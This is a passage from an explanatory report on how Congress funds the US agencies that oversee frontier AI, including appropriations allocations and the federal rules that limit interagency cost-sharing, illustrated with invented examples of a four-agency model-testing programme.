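# Coordinating US oversight of frontier AI across agencies with separate budgets

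## How Congress funds the agencies that oversee frontier AI

Several US agencies share oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some test new models for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer networks. Others restrict exports of advanced technology, protect networks from attack or enforce the law against companies. The agencies belong to different departments, and Congress funds them through different spending laws. A programme that depends on four agencies can therefore depend on four funding decisions by different groups of legislators, and the money may arrive in different amounts and on different dates.

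Congress funds these agencies because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that lets a named agency commit federal money for stated purposes during a stated period. The House and the Senate each have an Appropriations Committee, and each committee has had twelve subcommittees since 2007. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), a guide from Congress's research service, explains that each subcommittee manages one regular spending bill a year.

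### One year's money, from request to contract

An agency that wanted money for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, had to start asking more than a year earlier. Suppose an official at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, wanted to pay for tests of AI models that year. She would have made her case to NIST's budget staff in about the summer of 2025. The Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, would then have weighed her request against those of the weather service and the Census Bureau and sent a single submission to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

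The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles the President's budget and controls the release of funds. It normally receives the departments' submissions in early autumn, reviews them against the President's priorities and the total he is willing to propose, and returns its decisions towards the end of the year. Departments can appeal. This review is the first point at which anyone can compare different departments' requests on the same subject.

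The President must send the budget request to Congress by the first Monday in February, although it sometimes arrives late. Departments then send detailed justifications of their proposed spending. Hill Heat's *Continuation of Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Financial Services* (2026), a listing for a committee meeting on 22 April 2026, compares a House bill with the amount the President requested, so Congress had the fiscal 2027 request by that date. The request has no line for work the President assigns after sending it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Treasury made no specific request for fiscal 2027 money for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the President ordered it to form in a June 2026 executive order. Because the order came after the budget request, the missing request is not evidence that Treasury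 did not want the work.

Congress next sets a total. The two chambers can agree on one in a budget resolution, which is not a law and which the President does not sign. If they fail to agree, each chamber can adopt a substitute for its own use. The Appropriations Committees' share of the total is called the 302(a) allocation, after a section of the Congressional Budget Act. Each committee divides its share into twelve "302(b)" allocations, one for each subcommittee. Any member can object on the floor to a bill that exceeds its subcommittee's allocation.

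The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations 101* (2026) explains that the subcommittee decides how to divide the money under its ceiling. Once a bill has reached its ceiling, an extra $10 million for AI testing must come from something else in the same bill, unless the full committee revises the allocations.

The House Appropriations Committee approved the first six fiscal 2027 subcommittee allocations on 22 April 2026, by a vote of 32 to 28. Its *Committee Approves Numerous FY27 Subcommittee Allocations* (2026) lists among them $77.341 billion for Commerce, Justice and Science and $25.298 billion for Financial Services. By 30 June the full committee had approved all twelve appropriations bills. The figures below come from *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*, compiled at that point by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

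| Spending bill | Fiscal 2026, enacted ($bn) | Fiscal 2027, House committee ($bn) | House committee approval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and Food and Drug Administration | 26.7 | 26.3 | 29 April |
| Commerce, Justice, Science | 78.0 | 77.3 | 13 May |
| Defense | 838.7 | 1,072.0 | 24 June |
| Energy and Water Development | 58.0 | 58.5 | 20 May |
| Financial Services and General Government | 26.3 | 25.3 | 22 April |
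| Homeland Security | 64.4 | 64.9 | 11 June |
| Interior and Environment | 38.6 | 38.9 | 3 June |
| Labor, Health and Human Services, Education | 194.9 | 189.3 | 9 June |
| Legislative Branch | 7.3 | 7.3 | 20 May |
| Military Construction and Veterans Affairs | 153.3 | 157.0 | 21 April |
| State and Foreign Operations | 50.0 | 47.3 | 28 April |
| Transportation, Housing and Urban Development | 102.9 | 92.2 | 3 June |

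The Defense bill grew by $233 billion while the other eleven combined shrank by about $16 billion, so an agency's prospects for new money depended a good deal on which bill funded it. The table's Homeland Security figure for 2026 needs a caution. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Appropriations Watch* puts the enacted total at only $47.7 billion because the final law left out immigration enforcement and border operations.

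The Senate moved far more slowly. Its appropriators twice postponed their first committee votes in June because they could not agree on the allocations, especially the split between defence and non-defence spending. The committee's chair, Susan Collins, did not release the texts of the twelve Senate bills until 10–16 November, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

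A subcommittee normally holds hearings, drafts its bill and votes on amendments, and the full committee then does the same. After that the bill goes to the floor, where the Senate may need 60 votes to end debate. The two chambers must pass identical text before the President can sign it. The Senate's Commerce, Justice and Science text comes to $81.06 billion, $3.7 billion more than the House allocation. On 30 November 2026, two months into the fiscal year, none of the twelve bills had become law, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Agencies were running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally continues funding at the previous year's rates.

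When a bill becomes law, OMB releases the money to the agency, usually in instalments. The agency can then begin to obligate it, which means making binding commitments to spend it, such as signing a contract. Payment comes later, when the contractor delivers. According to Saturno and Lynch, an agency may not commit more than the amount in the law, use the money for a purpose the law does not cover, or commit it outside the stated period. With limited exceptions, it also may not refuse to spend the money.

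An appropriations law typically gives a lump sum to an account, such as an agency's research or salaries, and the appropriations committees explain in a written report how they expect the agency to divide it. The law may therefore not mention a small testing office. The report binds the agency only if the law incorporates it, but agencies tend to follow it because the same committees will consider their next funding request.

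### Authorisation and appropriation

Congress can also pass a law, called an authorisation, that creates a programme without paying for it. An authorisation can establish an agency, assign it duties, limit what it does and recommend a level of funding. Different committees write these laws. The science and commerce committees deal with NIST, for example, while the armed services and intelligence committees deal with the National Security Agency.

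If Congress passes a law requiring four agencies to test frontier models together and stating that $40 million "is authorised" for the purpose, the agencies still cannot sign contracts on the basis of that authorisation alone. Under House and Senate rules, the figure limits what appropriators may later provide. They may provide less or nothing, so a programme can exist in law for years without funding.

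Congress can also fund a programme that no earlier law has authorised. Both chambers have internal rules that discourage such spending, but Congress can set them aside. If it does, the appropriation can in effect serve as its own authorisation, and the agency may spend the funds. Supporters of a new testing programme would usually want both kinds of law, because the appropriation pays the staff and an authorisation can give the programme a settled mandate that an annual spending bill does not.

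### The agencies and the bills that fund them

Eight bodies matter most for this subject. One is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the testing centre at NIST. It opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took its present name in the autumn of 2026. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), this work focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

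The table takes the roles of the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Treasury from the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has a role because its head, Jay Clayton, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in autumn 2026 to coordinate AI policy. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among the task force's three vice chairs.

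| Agency | What it contributes | Spending bill |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, at NIST (Department of Commerce) | Tests advanced models, including before release, under voluntary agreements with developers | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Department of Commerce) | Controls exports of advanced technology, including AI chips | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| National Security Agency (Department of Defense) | Helps to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Defense |
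| CISA (Department of Homeland Security) | Directs the defence of civilian federal networks and gives states and operators of critical infrastructure access to defensive tools | Homeland Security |
| Department of the Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates their repair | Financial Services and General Government |
| Department of Energy laboratories | Supply supercomputers, nuclear expertise and security research | Energy and Water Development |
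| Federal Trade Commission | Enforces consumer protection and competition law against AI companies | Financial Services and General Government |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the intelligence agencies; its head chairs the Super Intelligence Force | Defense |

Five appropriations bills fund the eight bodies. Each bill has a subcommittee in each chamber, so ten subcommittees make decisions about some part of frontier AI oversight, and none has this as its main job. They also have limited ability to share information, because Congress keeps most details of the intelligence agencies' budgets secret. A member of the Commerce, Justice and Science subcommittee may have no clear idea how much the National Security Agency spends on testing AI models.

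Congress groups agencies into appropriations bills by department and old committee habits, without regard to their work on AI. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security share a bill because both belong to Commerce, although CAISI examines software in a laboratory and the bureau licenses exports. The National Security Agency and CISA work on closely related cyber problems but are funded through different bills.

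### Why one programme becomes several decisions

Each agency's share of a joint programme competes for money with the other items in that agency's appropriations bill, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The Senate version of the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, for example, would give NASA $24.9 billion, the Federal Bureau of Investigation $11.5 billion and the National Science Foundation $8.8 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. NIST would receive $1.1 billion. CAISI, a small part of NIST, has about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, or roughly one dollar in every 8,000 in the bill.

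Congress can't easily refuse money to some of the other programmes in the same bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the 2030 census as a constitutional obligation whose costs rise steeply in the last years of the decade, and the committee added substantial money for it. A legislator who wants to double CAISSI's budget has to find $10 million among the census, the FBI, the prisons and the space programme. She cannot offer to take it from a weapons programme, even if she and most of her colleagues think AI testing is worth more, because that is in another subcommittee's bill.

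The Homeland Security bill funds both CISA and the immigration agencies, and in early 2026 a dispute over immigration enforcement held up the whole bill. The Senate removed it from a larger package and passed five other bills by 71 votes to 29, according to *Senate Passes Five Funding Bills, Strips Out DHS Bill*, from the Office of Senator Patty Murray. Those five included the Defense bill, which funds the National Security Agency, and the Financial Services bill, which funds Treasury. CISA's funding was held up for reasons unrelated to the three agencies' work on AI.

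A second difficulty is that no subcommittee is accountable for the result of a joint programme. If the programme fails because one participating agency had no money, the subcommittees that funded their shares have done their part. The subcommittee that declined can reasonably reply that it had to stay within its spending ceiling and that the programme mostly benefited other departments. An official who defends the programme at a hearing can speak only for her own agency's portion, and the legislators at that hearing can change only that portion.

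Agencies also have a related problem, which economists call a spillover, when one agency pays for something that benefits others too. Suppose an Energy Department laboratory could build a secure facility for testing frontier models at a cost of $10 million. The facility is worth $6 million to the Energy Department's own work and $5 million each to CAISI, the National Security Agency and CISA, which could all use the results. The total benefit is $21 million, so the government as a whole should build it. But the Energy Department would lose $4 million by building it alone, and could spend the money on a project whose benefits go to the department itself, so its budget office has good reason to leave the facility out of its request.

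Suppose a piece of shared work costs *c* and is worth *b* to the agency that pays for it and *s* to all the other agencies together. The work is worth doing when *b* + *s* is greater than *c*, but an agency that considers only its own mission will fund it only when *b* is greater than *c*. When *c* is between *b* and *b* + *s*, the work is useful but no single agency has a reason to fund it. This range widens as *s* grows. Testing frontier models is likely to have a large *s*, because one thorough examination of a model can serve every agency that has to deal with it.

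This argument about incentives does not show how much useful work goes unfunded, and several things can offset those incentives. An agency may want a new field for itself and pay more than its share to lead. OMB can tell a department to include an item the department would have left out. Congressional party leaders and the heads of the full committees usually help settle the final bills, often several at once, and they can fix a gap between bills if somebody brings it to them. But they also have much larger disputes to settle than a missing $10 million in an $80 billion bill. They are most likely to fix the gap when the President or a senior appropriator has taken a personal interest.

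### An invented example with four equal parts

Suppose four agencies plan a one-year, $40 million testing programme. CAISI, the National Security Agency, an Energy Department laboratory and CISA each request $10 million, and each request goes into a different bill. With full funding, the programme assesses 40 models or major updates at $1 million each. If Congress cuts one part, the effect depends on how the agencies have divided the work.

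In the first version, each agency has the staff and equipment to carry out a complete assessment alone, and each does ten. If the Homeland Security bill leaves out CISA's share, the programme loses a quarter of its money, and the other three agencies still complete 30 of the 40 assessments.

In the second version, an assessment is complete only when it has passed through all four stages. CAISSI runs the general tests, the National Security Agency adds classified tests of cyber abilities, the Energy laboratory examines what information the model can give about nuclear weapons, and CISA turns the findings into warnings for the companies that run power grids and water systems. Each stage costs $250,000, so $10 million pays for a participant to carry out its stage 40 times. If CISA has no money, the other three can still spend $30 million on tests, but no assessments are completed and no findings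 reach the companies they were meant to protect.

| | Money left | Assessments if the parts can replace one another | Assessments if every part is indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | $40 million | 40 | 40 |
| One part cut by half | $35 million | 35 | 20 |
| One part cut to nothing | $30 million | 30 | 0 |

The middle row shows that even a partial cut to one agency's budget limits the whole programme. With $5 million, CISA can handle only 20 assessments, so the programme completes 20, and the other three agencies hold a combined $15 million for work on assessments that won't be completed. Output in the second version depends on the smallest of the four budgets, rather than on their sum as in the first.

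The same arithmetic applies to risk. If each part has a 90% chance of full funding and a 10% chance of none, and the four decisions are independent, the chance that all four parts are funded is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If every part is indispensable, the programme would then complete about 26 assessments on average, compared with 36 if the whole $40 million were in one bill with the same 90% chance.

With replaceable parts, the average is 36 under either arrangement, but separate bills are safer because they reduce the chance of losing everything from one in ten to one in ten thousand. The real odds would lie between those two figures, since a general squeeze on domestic spending would threaten several of the bills together.

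Most programmes would include some work that several agencies could learn to do, such as running a standard cyber test, and some that very few could take over, such as work that relies on the National Security Agency's classified knowledge or the Energy Department laboratories' nuclear expertise. Planners can reduce the dependence on a single agency somewhat by building duplicate capacity for the stage whose funding looks least secure, but they would then pay twice for some equipment and staff in years when every appropriations bill passes.

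The second version of the example also makes the spillover worse. The subcommittee that drops the fourth part can move the $10 million it saves under its own ceiling to something its members care about. All 40 assessments are then lost, and most of that loss falls on agencies funded by the other three bills.

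## Legal rules on paying for work shared by several agencies

In the invented testing programme, the Homeland Security bill left out CISA's $10 million, but the other three agencies still had $30 million between them. Federal law mostly stops those three from paying CISA's share, although it lets agencies buy work from one another and split the cost of some projects. Whether an arrangement is lawful often depends on how it is set up, including who signs the contract and whether the money pays for a set of tests or for a committee's office.

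Much of the detailed law comes from decisions by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, on how agencies may use appropriated money. Agencies generally follow those decisions, but the Justice Department gives the executive branch its own legal advice and does not regard GAO's opinions as binding.

### Limits on an agency's own money

Section 1301 of title 31 of the U.S. Code allows an agency to use an appropriation only for its stated purposes. Since no appropriation lists every expense, agencies may also buy what they reasonably need to carry out a listed purpose. Under GAO's usual test, the expense must contribute to the appropriation's purpose, no law may forbid it, and no other appropriation may cover it more specifically. The National Security Agency could therefore pay to test whether a model can break into a military network, but it would struggle to justify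 testing whether the same model misleads consumers about loans, which is the Federal Trade Commission's kind of work.

Section 1341 of the Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing more money than an appropriation contains, or signing a contract before Congress has provided the money, unless another law permits it. If CISA has no money for its part of the programme, its managers can't hire a contractor in October and hope that a later bill covers the cost. Section 1342 bars agencies from accepting voluntary services beyond what the law authorises, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Without that rule, a manager who ran out of money could let people work unpaid and leave Congress to face their claims for wages.

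An agency head must report violations of the Act to the President and Congress, and the officials responsible may face discipline. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutions are almost unknown, but the duty to report is enough to make most budget officers careful.

Section 1532 also bars an agency from moving money from one appropriation account to another, or into a shared working fund, unless a law authorises the move. Under section 3302, an official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury. If a company or another department gave CAISSI $2 million towards its tests, CAISSI would need legal authority to keep and spend it.

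GAO derives the rule against augmentation from these statutes. Augmentation means adding to an agency's appropriation from another source without permission from Congress. When Congress gives an agency $10 million for an activity, it is also deciding that the agency should not spend $40 million on it. If other departments could make up the difference, the appropriation would do little to limit spending. A President could also collect money from the departments to keep running a programme that Congress had refused to fund.

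The rule prevents the simplest way to save the testing programme. CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department can't each send CISA $3.3 million to replace the money Congress withheld, even if all four agency heads agree and total federal spending stays the same. The Energy Department could probably pay to warn electricity companies itself, because it is itself responsible for the security of the power grid. It has no similar responsibility for water systems, so their operators might still get no warning.

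### Sharing the cost of a project

Under the general rule in GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008), agencies that each benefit from a project may divide its cost in proportion to their benefits, unless one of them already has a duty to do the work without reimbursement. In 1925, for example, several agencies wanted three stations, supervised by the Geological Survey, to measure the flow of the Colorado River. The government's auditors found that the Survey was not already required to provide the stations as part of its job, so the Federal Power Commission could pay its fair share.

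This rule could avoid the spillover problem in the earlier example of the $10 million testing facility. If the four agencies divided the cost in proportion to their benefits, the Energy Department would pay about $2.9 million and the others about $2.4 million each. Every agency would gain more than it paid, and the Energy Department would no longer have a reason to leave the facility out of its request.

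The solution still needs money from four appropriations bills. Each agency's appropriation must also already allow spending on the project because, as GAO explains, joint funding may not expand what any contributing appropriation can be used for. The agencies may put their shares into a working fund, an account that makes shared money easier to handle, but each contribution keeps its original purpose and expiry date. If Congress had already told the Energy Department to build the facility from its own budget, the other agencies' payments would be an augmentation of its appropriation.

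### The ban on joint financing of boards and councils

Stricter rules apply when agencies share the cost of a group, such as a board or council. Congress first restricted spending on such groups in 1842, after President Tyler appointed a commission to investigate the New York customs house. Section 1346 still generally bars the use of public money for commissions, councils and boards that no law has authorised. In 1945 Congress made an exception for interagency groups working on matters of common interest. For the next two decades, a President could create such a group and fund it indefinitely with contributions from its member agencies.

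Congress then began to close the exception. Several spending acts for fiscal 1969 prohibited contributions to interagency groups without specific congressional approval, and the Treasury spending act for fiscal 1972 applied the prohibition to the whole government. In 1982 Congress changed the wording to require approval by statute, which ended an argument about whether a committee's consent was enough.

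The fiscal 2006 version, which GAO reproduces, bars agencies from using money "in this or any other Act" for the interagency financing of boards, commissions, councils, committees or similar groups without "prior and specific statutory approval to receive financial support from more than one agency". The ban applies even if the group itself is not an interagency body. The only named exception is for the Federal Executive Boards, which coordinate federal offices outside Washington.

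The ban lasts only as long as Congress renews it each year, usually in the government-wide provisions of the Financial Services spending act. In the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026), those provisions form Title VII of Division E. A lawyer advising on a particular year's money has to check the wording in that year's act.

GAO's best-known decisions on the ban concern the Federal Executive Boards, which Congress later exempted. President Kennedy created the boards in 1961, and Congress gave them no charter or money. In fiscal 1984 the Veterans Administration's hospital in Dallas paid the local board's costs and billed each participating agency for a share. The Small Business Administration refused to pay, and GAO agreed in *Veterans Administration Funding of Federal Executive Boards* (1986) that the arrangement was unlawful.

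The Office of Personnel Management, which oversaw the boards, had defended the contributions. It argued that each agency was carrying out the purposes of its own appropriation, that the boards created no extra expense, and that Congress had known about the payments and never expressly stopped them. GAO answered that the boards lacked the necessary statute and that Congress had plainly disapproved of "passing the hat". But it found nothing to prevent one agency with a primary interest in a board from paying the whole bill.

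The Veterans Administration then asked what counted as a primary interest. The reply, *Veterans Administration Funding of Federal Executive Boards* (1987), was that the paying agency must have a substantial stake in the outcome and the venture must further that agency's mission. If several agencies have an equal stake, they must agree on one to pay the full cost or ask Congress to name a source of funds. The ban also covers in-kind support, such as office supplies and support staff. Sending an official to a meeting does not count as financial support, because the agency benefits directly from taking part.

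There is no exemption for small sums. In a 1974 memorandum, GAO considered one board that charged each member $20 a year and another that charged $100, and found no specific congressional approval for either. The question came from GAO's own field managers, whose boards had asked them to pay out of their own pockets. GAO concluded that it could not pay the charges for them, and in 1977 it recommended that the executive branch take the problem to Congress. Congress did not exempt the boards until 1996.

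The ban preserves Congress's control over new bodies, but it makes modest cooperation difficult. When Congress was considering the ban in 1968, agency officials objected that it appeared to outlaw financing any interagency operation. The Office of Personnel Management also believed that agencies took more responsibility for a board when they helped pay for it. Letting one agency pay for everything also brings back the spillover problem.

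Agencies need statutory approval to fund a shared body, even if a presidential order creates it. GAO describes a 1980 opinion that the President could lawfully create the proposed Radiation Policy Council to last more than a year, but that several agencies could not finance it together without a statute. The same reasoning would apply to the Super Intelligence Force. Its members can attend meetings and share information, but they would need statutory approval to split the cost of its staff.

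Congress has sometimes approved shared funding in general terms. The fiscal 2006 act let agencies jointly fund specific projects, workshops and studies for the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy. Some other laws approve shared funding for a named coordination office.

If agencies break the ban, the group or agency that received the money should return it. The refund may be of little use to the contributor, since expired money can't pay for anything new. GAO also considers it inappropriate to pursue the officials who approved the payments if the recipient used the money for one of its own authorised purposes, because the government as a whole has lost nothing.

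### Four agencies and a joint secretariat

Suppose CAISI, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and CISA form a council on frontier AI testing. They want a permanent secretariat with a director, a small staff and a budget of $8 million a year, and each is willing to give $2 million. No statute approves shared financing for the council.

| Arrangement | Lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
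| Each agency pays $2 million into one account for the secretariat | No | Several agencies would be financing one group without statutory approval |
| CAISSI pays all the bills and charges each of the others $2 million | No | The Veterans Administration did the same in Dallas |
| Each agency supplies staff and equipment worth $2 million | No | The ban also covers support in kind |
| CAISSI pays the whole $8 million and the others attend meetings | Yes, if CAISSI has the money and its appropriation covers the work | One agency with a substantial stake may pay everything |
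| Each agency spends $2 million on its own staff, who prepare its own tests and attend the council | Yes | Each agency is paying for its own work |
| Each agency pays $2 million towards a set of tests whose results all four need | Yes, if each appropriation covers the tests and no agency already has to do them from its own budget | The agencies are sharing a project |
| Congress passes a law that lets the four agencies finance the secretariat | Yes, within the terms of the law | The group has statutory approval |

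The fourth arrangement is lawful but hardly practical for CAISI. Its budget is about $10 million, and paying for the secretariat would leave $2 million for testing. The National Security Agency could more easily afford it, but the director would then probably work for an intelligence agency, which might make companies and the civilian agencies less comfortable with the secretariat.

Calling the secretariat a project would probably not exempt it from the ban. In 1969 the Veterans Administration wanted to hire a director for a training programme for federal hospital administrators and split the contract's cost among the participating agencies. GAO found that this also needed specific approval. It later applied the ban to a plan to buy fundraising services from an interagency body for the government's workplace charity campaign. Four agencies that each ordered $2 million of "secretariat services"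 from their own council would therefore take a considerable legal risk.

Without a new law, the agencies' safest course is to pay for the tests separately from the council's office. If tests account for $7 million of the $8 million, the four agencies can share that cost at $1.75 million each. CAISSI alone could then pay the remaining $1 million for the office, for a total of $2.75 million. Some costs would be hard to classify, such as the salary of a scientist who both runs tests and prepares the council's papers, so the agencies' lawyers would want records of how such people spend their time.

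### Ordering work under the Economy Act

The Economy Act, now section 1535, lets one federal agency order goods or services from another and pay for them. Agencies use it when no more specific law applies. Suppose CISA wants a federal laboratory to test whether a new model could help an attacker disable water pumps. The order would go through these steps.

1. CISA checks that it has money available and that the tests serve a purpose of its appropriation. Under the U.S. Code (2012), any condition on CISA's own purchases also applies to the order.
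2. The head of CISA, or an official acting for the head, decides that the order is in the government's best interest and that a private company could not do the work as conveniently or cheaply.
3. The laboratory confirms that it can do the work itself or hire a contractor to do it.
4. The two agencies sign a written agreement that describes the tests, the price and the dates. The signed order obligates CISA's money.
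5. CISA pays either in advance or after the work. If it pays in advance, the agencies later adjust the amount to the actual cost.
6. When CISA's money reaches its expiry date, CISA releases whatever part of the order the laboratory has not yet used or committed.

Congress allows the laboratory to keep the payment under section 1536 of the U.S. Code. An advance goes into a special working fund, and a later payment normally goes to the account that funded the work. The price should match the actual cost. If the laboratory charged too much, CISA would be augmenting the laboratory's budget, and if it charged too little, the laboratory would be spending its own appropriation on CISA's tests.

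An Economy Act order can't give either agency a power that neither had before. The Counterintelligence Field Activity, a unit of the Defense Department, once used an interagency agreement to get office space through GovWorks, a contracting office in the Interior Department. GAO's *Interagency Agreements* (2007) explained that leasing the space required either a delegation from the government's property agency or separate statutory authority.

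Agencies have also used such orders to keep money from expiring, which auditors call parking. In an arrangement that GAO found improper, the Defense Department repeatedly sent GovWorks money that was good for one year without specifying what to buy. GovWorks held the money until well after it expired and then used it for contracts on the department's behalf.

In the testing programme, the National Security Agency (NSA) might try to order the missing infrastructure warnings from CISA. It would first have to show that warning water companies served a purpose of the NSA's own appropriation. Even then, CISA already has the job of helping critical infrastructure companies, so the payment would be an augmentation if Congress expected CISA to issue the warnings from its own budget. An order for something outside CISA's normal duties, such as a special analysis of a classified network, would be easier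 to justify legally.

### NIST and the Energy laboratories

Some agencies have their own legal authority to work for others. Under section 273 of title 15, NIST may carry out its functions for other parts of the government and for companies and universities. Other provisions of the same title let it charge for the work and put advances and reimbursements into a working capital fund. CAISI is part of NIST, so it could test a model for the Treasury at the Treasury's expense without relying on the Economy Act, as long as the test falls within NIST's functions.

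The Department of Energy's laboratories do a good deal of work for other agencies through what the department calls Strategic Partnership Projects. The customer normally pays the full cost, and the work must not interfere with the department's own programmes. Under the Homeland Security Act, the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, can buy work from these laboratories on the same terms as other customers, contract directly with a laboratory or become a joint sponsor of one.

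The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to run research and demonstration projects with money from several agencies. In a 1972 decision, GAO found that several environmental laws that authorised or directed the agency to cooperate with other bodies were sufficient authority for the agreements and the transfers of money. GAO distinguished these projects, in which every participant had an interest, from Economy Act orders, in which the agency doing the work merely provides a routine service.

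An agency such as CISA can use these authorities to order a test from NIST only if it has money to spend, and that money keeps its original purpose limits after the transfer. Relying on orders from other agencies can also make planning difficult. If half of CAISI's staff depended on such orders, a cut in the Defense or Homeland Security appropriations bill could lead to job losses at NIST even if NIST's own appropriation had grown. The ordering agencies would also choose much of CAISI's work, and they might not choose the tests it considered most urgent.

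### A $3 million order at the end of the year

The legal basis of an order can determine what happens to the money when it expires. Suppose CISA signs a $3 million Economy Act order for work at a laboratory staffed by government employees, using money that Congress has provided for fiscal 2026 only. By midnight on 30 September 2026, the laboratory has used or committed $0.8 million on the order through staff time and equipment contracts.

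CISA obligated the full $3 million when it signed the order. Under section 1535(d), in the U.S. Code's *31 USC 1535*, the money stays obligated only to the extent that the laboratory has itself incurred obligations by providing the services or making an authorised contract with somebody else to provide them. The calculation is:

$3.0 million ordered − $0.8 million obligated by the laboratory = $2.2 million released.

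The laboratory can't use the $2.2 million to finish the tests in October. If CISA paid in advance, the laboratory must give that money back. The money returns to CISA's fiscal 2026 account, which has now expired. Section 1502, headed *Balances available* (2013) in the U.S. Code, limits such money to expenses properly incurred and contracts properly made during its period. For five more years, CISA can use the balance to correct or settle old commitments, such as a bill that is higher than expected. The Treasury then cancels what remains.

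CISA can no longer use the $2.2 million to buy the rest of the work, although the government as a whole keeps the money. To finish the tests, CISA must place a new $2.2 million order with fiscal 2027 money, which it may have planned to use for something else.

| Situation on 30 September 2026 | Still obligated | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Economy Act order, laboratory has obligated $0.8 million | $0.8 million | $2.2 million |
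| The same order, but the laboratory has also signed a valid $1.5 million contract for the tests | $2.3 million | $0.7 million |
| A valid order of the same size under a separate law, such as NIST's own authority | $3.0 million | Nothing |
| Economy Act order with money that Congress made available for two years, in the first year | $3.0 million | Nothing yet |

In the third case, section 1535(d) does not apply because the order was not placed under the Economy Act. The laboratory can continue into fiscal 2027 with the original $3 million, as a private contractor could. CISA must still have had a genuine need for the work in fiscal 2026, and the agreement must have been specific enough to bind both sides. A one-page order signed on 29 September for "AI support as required" would fail that test under either law.

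Private contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories. When another agency orders work from one of these laboratories, the date the department commits that agency's money to the contractor's contract can matter more than the date a scientist starts work. An agency that orders work late in the year should find out the commitment date before it signs.

### Lending staff

One agency can also lend an employee to another, which officials call a detail. If the borrowing agency repays the salary, the detail usually works like any other Economy Act order. For example, CISA might lend CAISI a cybersecurity analyst for a year at a cost of $200,000 in pay and benefits. CAISI would repay that amount from an appropriation that covers the analyst's work, and CISA could use the payment to hire a temporary replacement.

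Lending staff without reimbursement is harder to justify, because CISA would be paying for work that Congress had funded at CAISI. GAO decided in 1985 that such loans generally break the purpose rule and augment the borrower's appropriation. It allowed exceptions if the work relates to the lender's own programmes and helps it carry out a purpose of its appropriation, or if the loan has a negligible effect on the lender's spending.

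If the analyst tests whether models can attack power stations, CISA can plausibly argue that it needs the results for its own defensive work. It couldn't make that argument if she spent the year managing CAISI's recruitment.

Some laws override these limits. White House offices, for instance, can borrow staff from the departments without paying for the first 180 days of a detail in a fiscal year. Intelligence agencies can also borrow staff from elsewhere in the government for a limited period without paying for them. This could make it easier for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence than for CAISI to assemble a small AI team.

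Details, which are temporary loans of staff, are most useful when an agency needs one person's knowledge quickly. The lending agency loses an employee whose skills may be just as scarce there, and it may call her back when its own work becomes urgent. The ban on joint financing also limits loans to the hypothetical secretariat, since lending someone to support a council is a contribution in kind. CISA could send the analyst to the council's meetings as its representative, but she could not also run the council's office at CISA's expense.

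### Moving money between and within accounts

A transfer moves money from one appropriation account to another and requires statutory authority. Many annual spending acts allow limited transfers among a department's own accounts. For years, the acts that fund the Commerce Department have let it transfer up to 5% of an appropriation to another Commerce account, as long as no account grows by more than 10%. The Secretary of Commerce can use this authority to move money to NIST from other parts of the department, but not from the Defense or Energy Department.

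Congress occasionally writes a clause that lets money move between departments. A Senate version of the fiscal 2026 Financial Services bill contained $21 million for the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies. The committee's chair could transfer the money to any department represented on it, with prior approval from both Appropriations Committees. The text of the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* that the House sent to the Senate put $70 million into a fund for electronic government and allowed transfers from it to other agencies for that work. Both provisions start with a single sum in one bill, as larger pooled accounts do.

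Reprogramming means moving money from one use to another within the same account. Because most appropriations are lump sums, an agency can often do this legally without a new law. The appropriations committees still want to know when an agency departs from the plan they approved, and recent acts funding Commerce have required 15 days' notice before a department adds more than $500,000 or 10%, whichever is less, to an existing programme. For a programme of CAISSI's size, 10% would be about $1 million, so the $500,000 threshold would apply if the committees treated CAISSI as a separate programme.

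Some spending laws require agencies to get the appropriations committees' approval as well as notify them. A 1983 Supreme Court decision casts doubt on whether a committee alone can legally veto an agency's action. Agencies usually wait for approval anyway, just as they tend to follow the committees' reports.

Reprogramming may be CISA's most realistic way to fund the missing part of the testing programme. If the account that pays for its cybersecurity work is a lump sum, and no provision forbids the testing, CISA could notify the committees and move $10 million from another activity in that account. The other three agencies would pay nothing, but CISA would have to give up $10 million of work it had told Congress it would do, and the committees might object.

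## Stopgap funding, shutdowns and expiry dates

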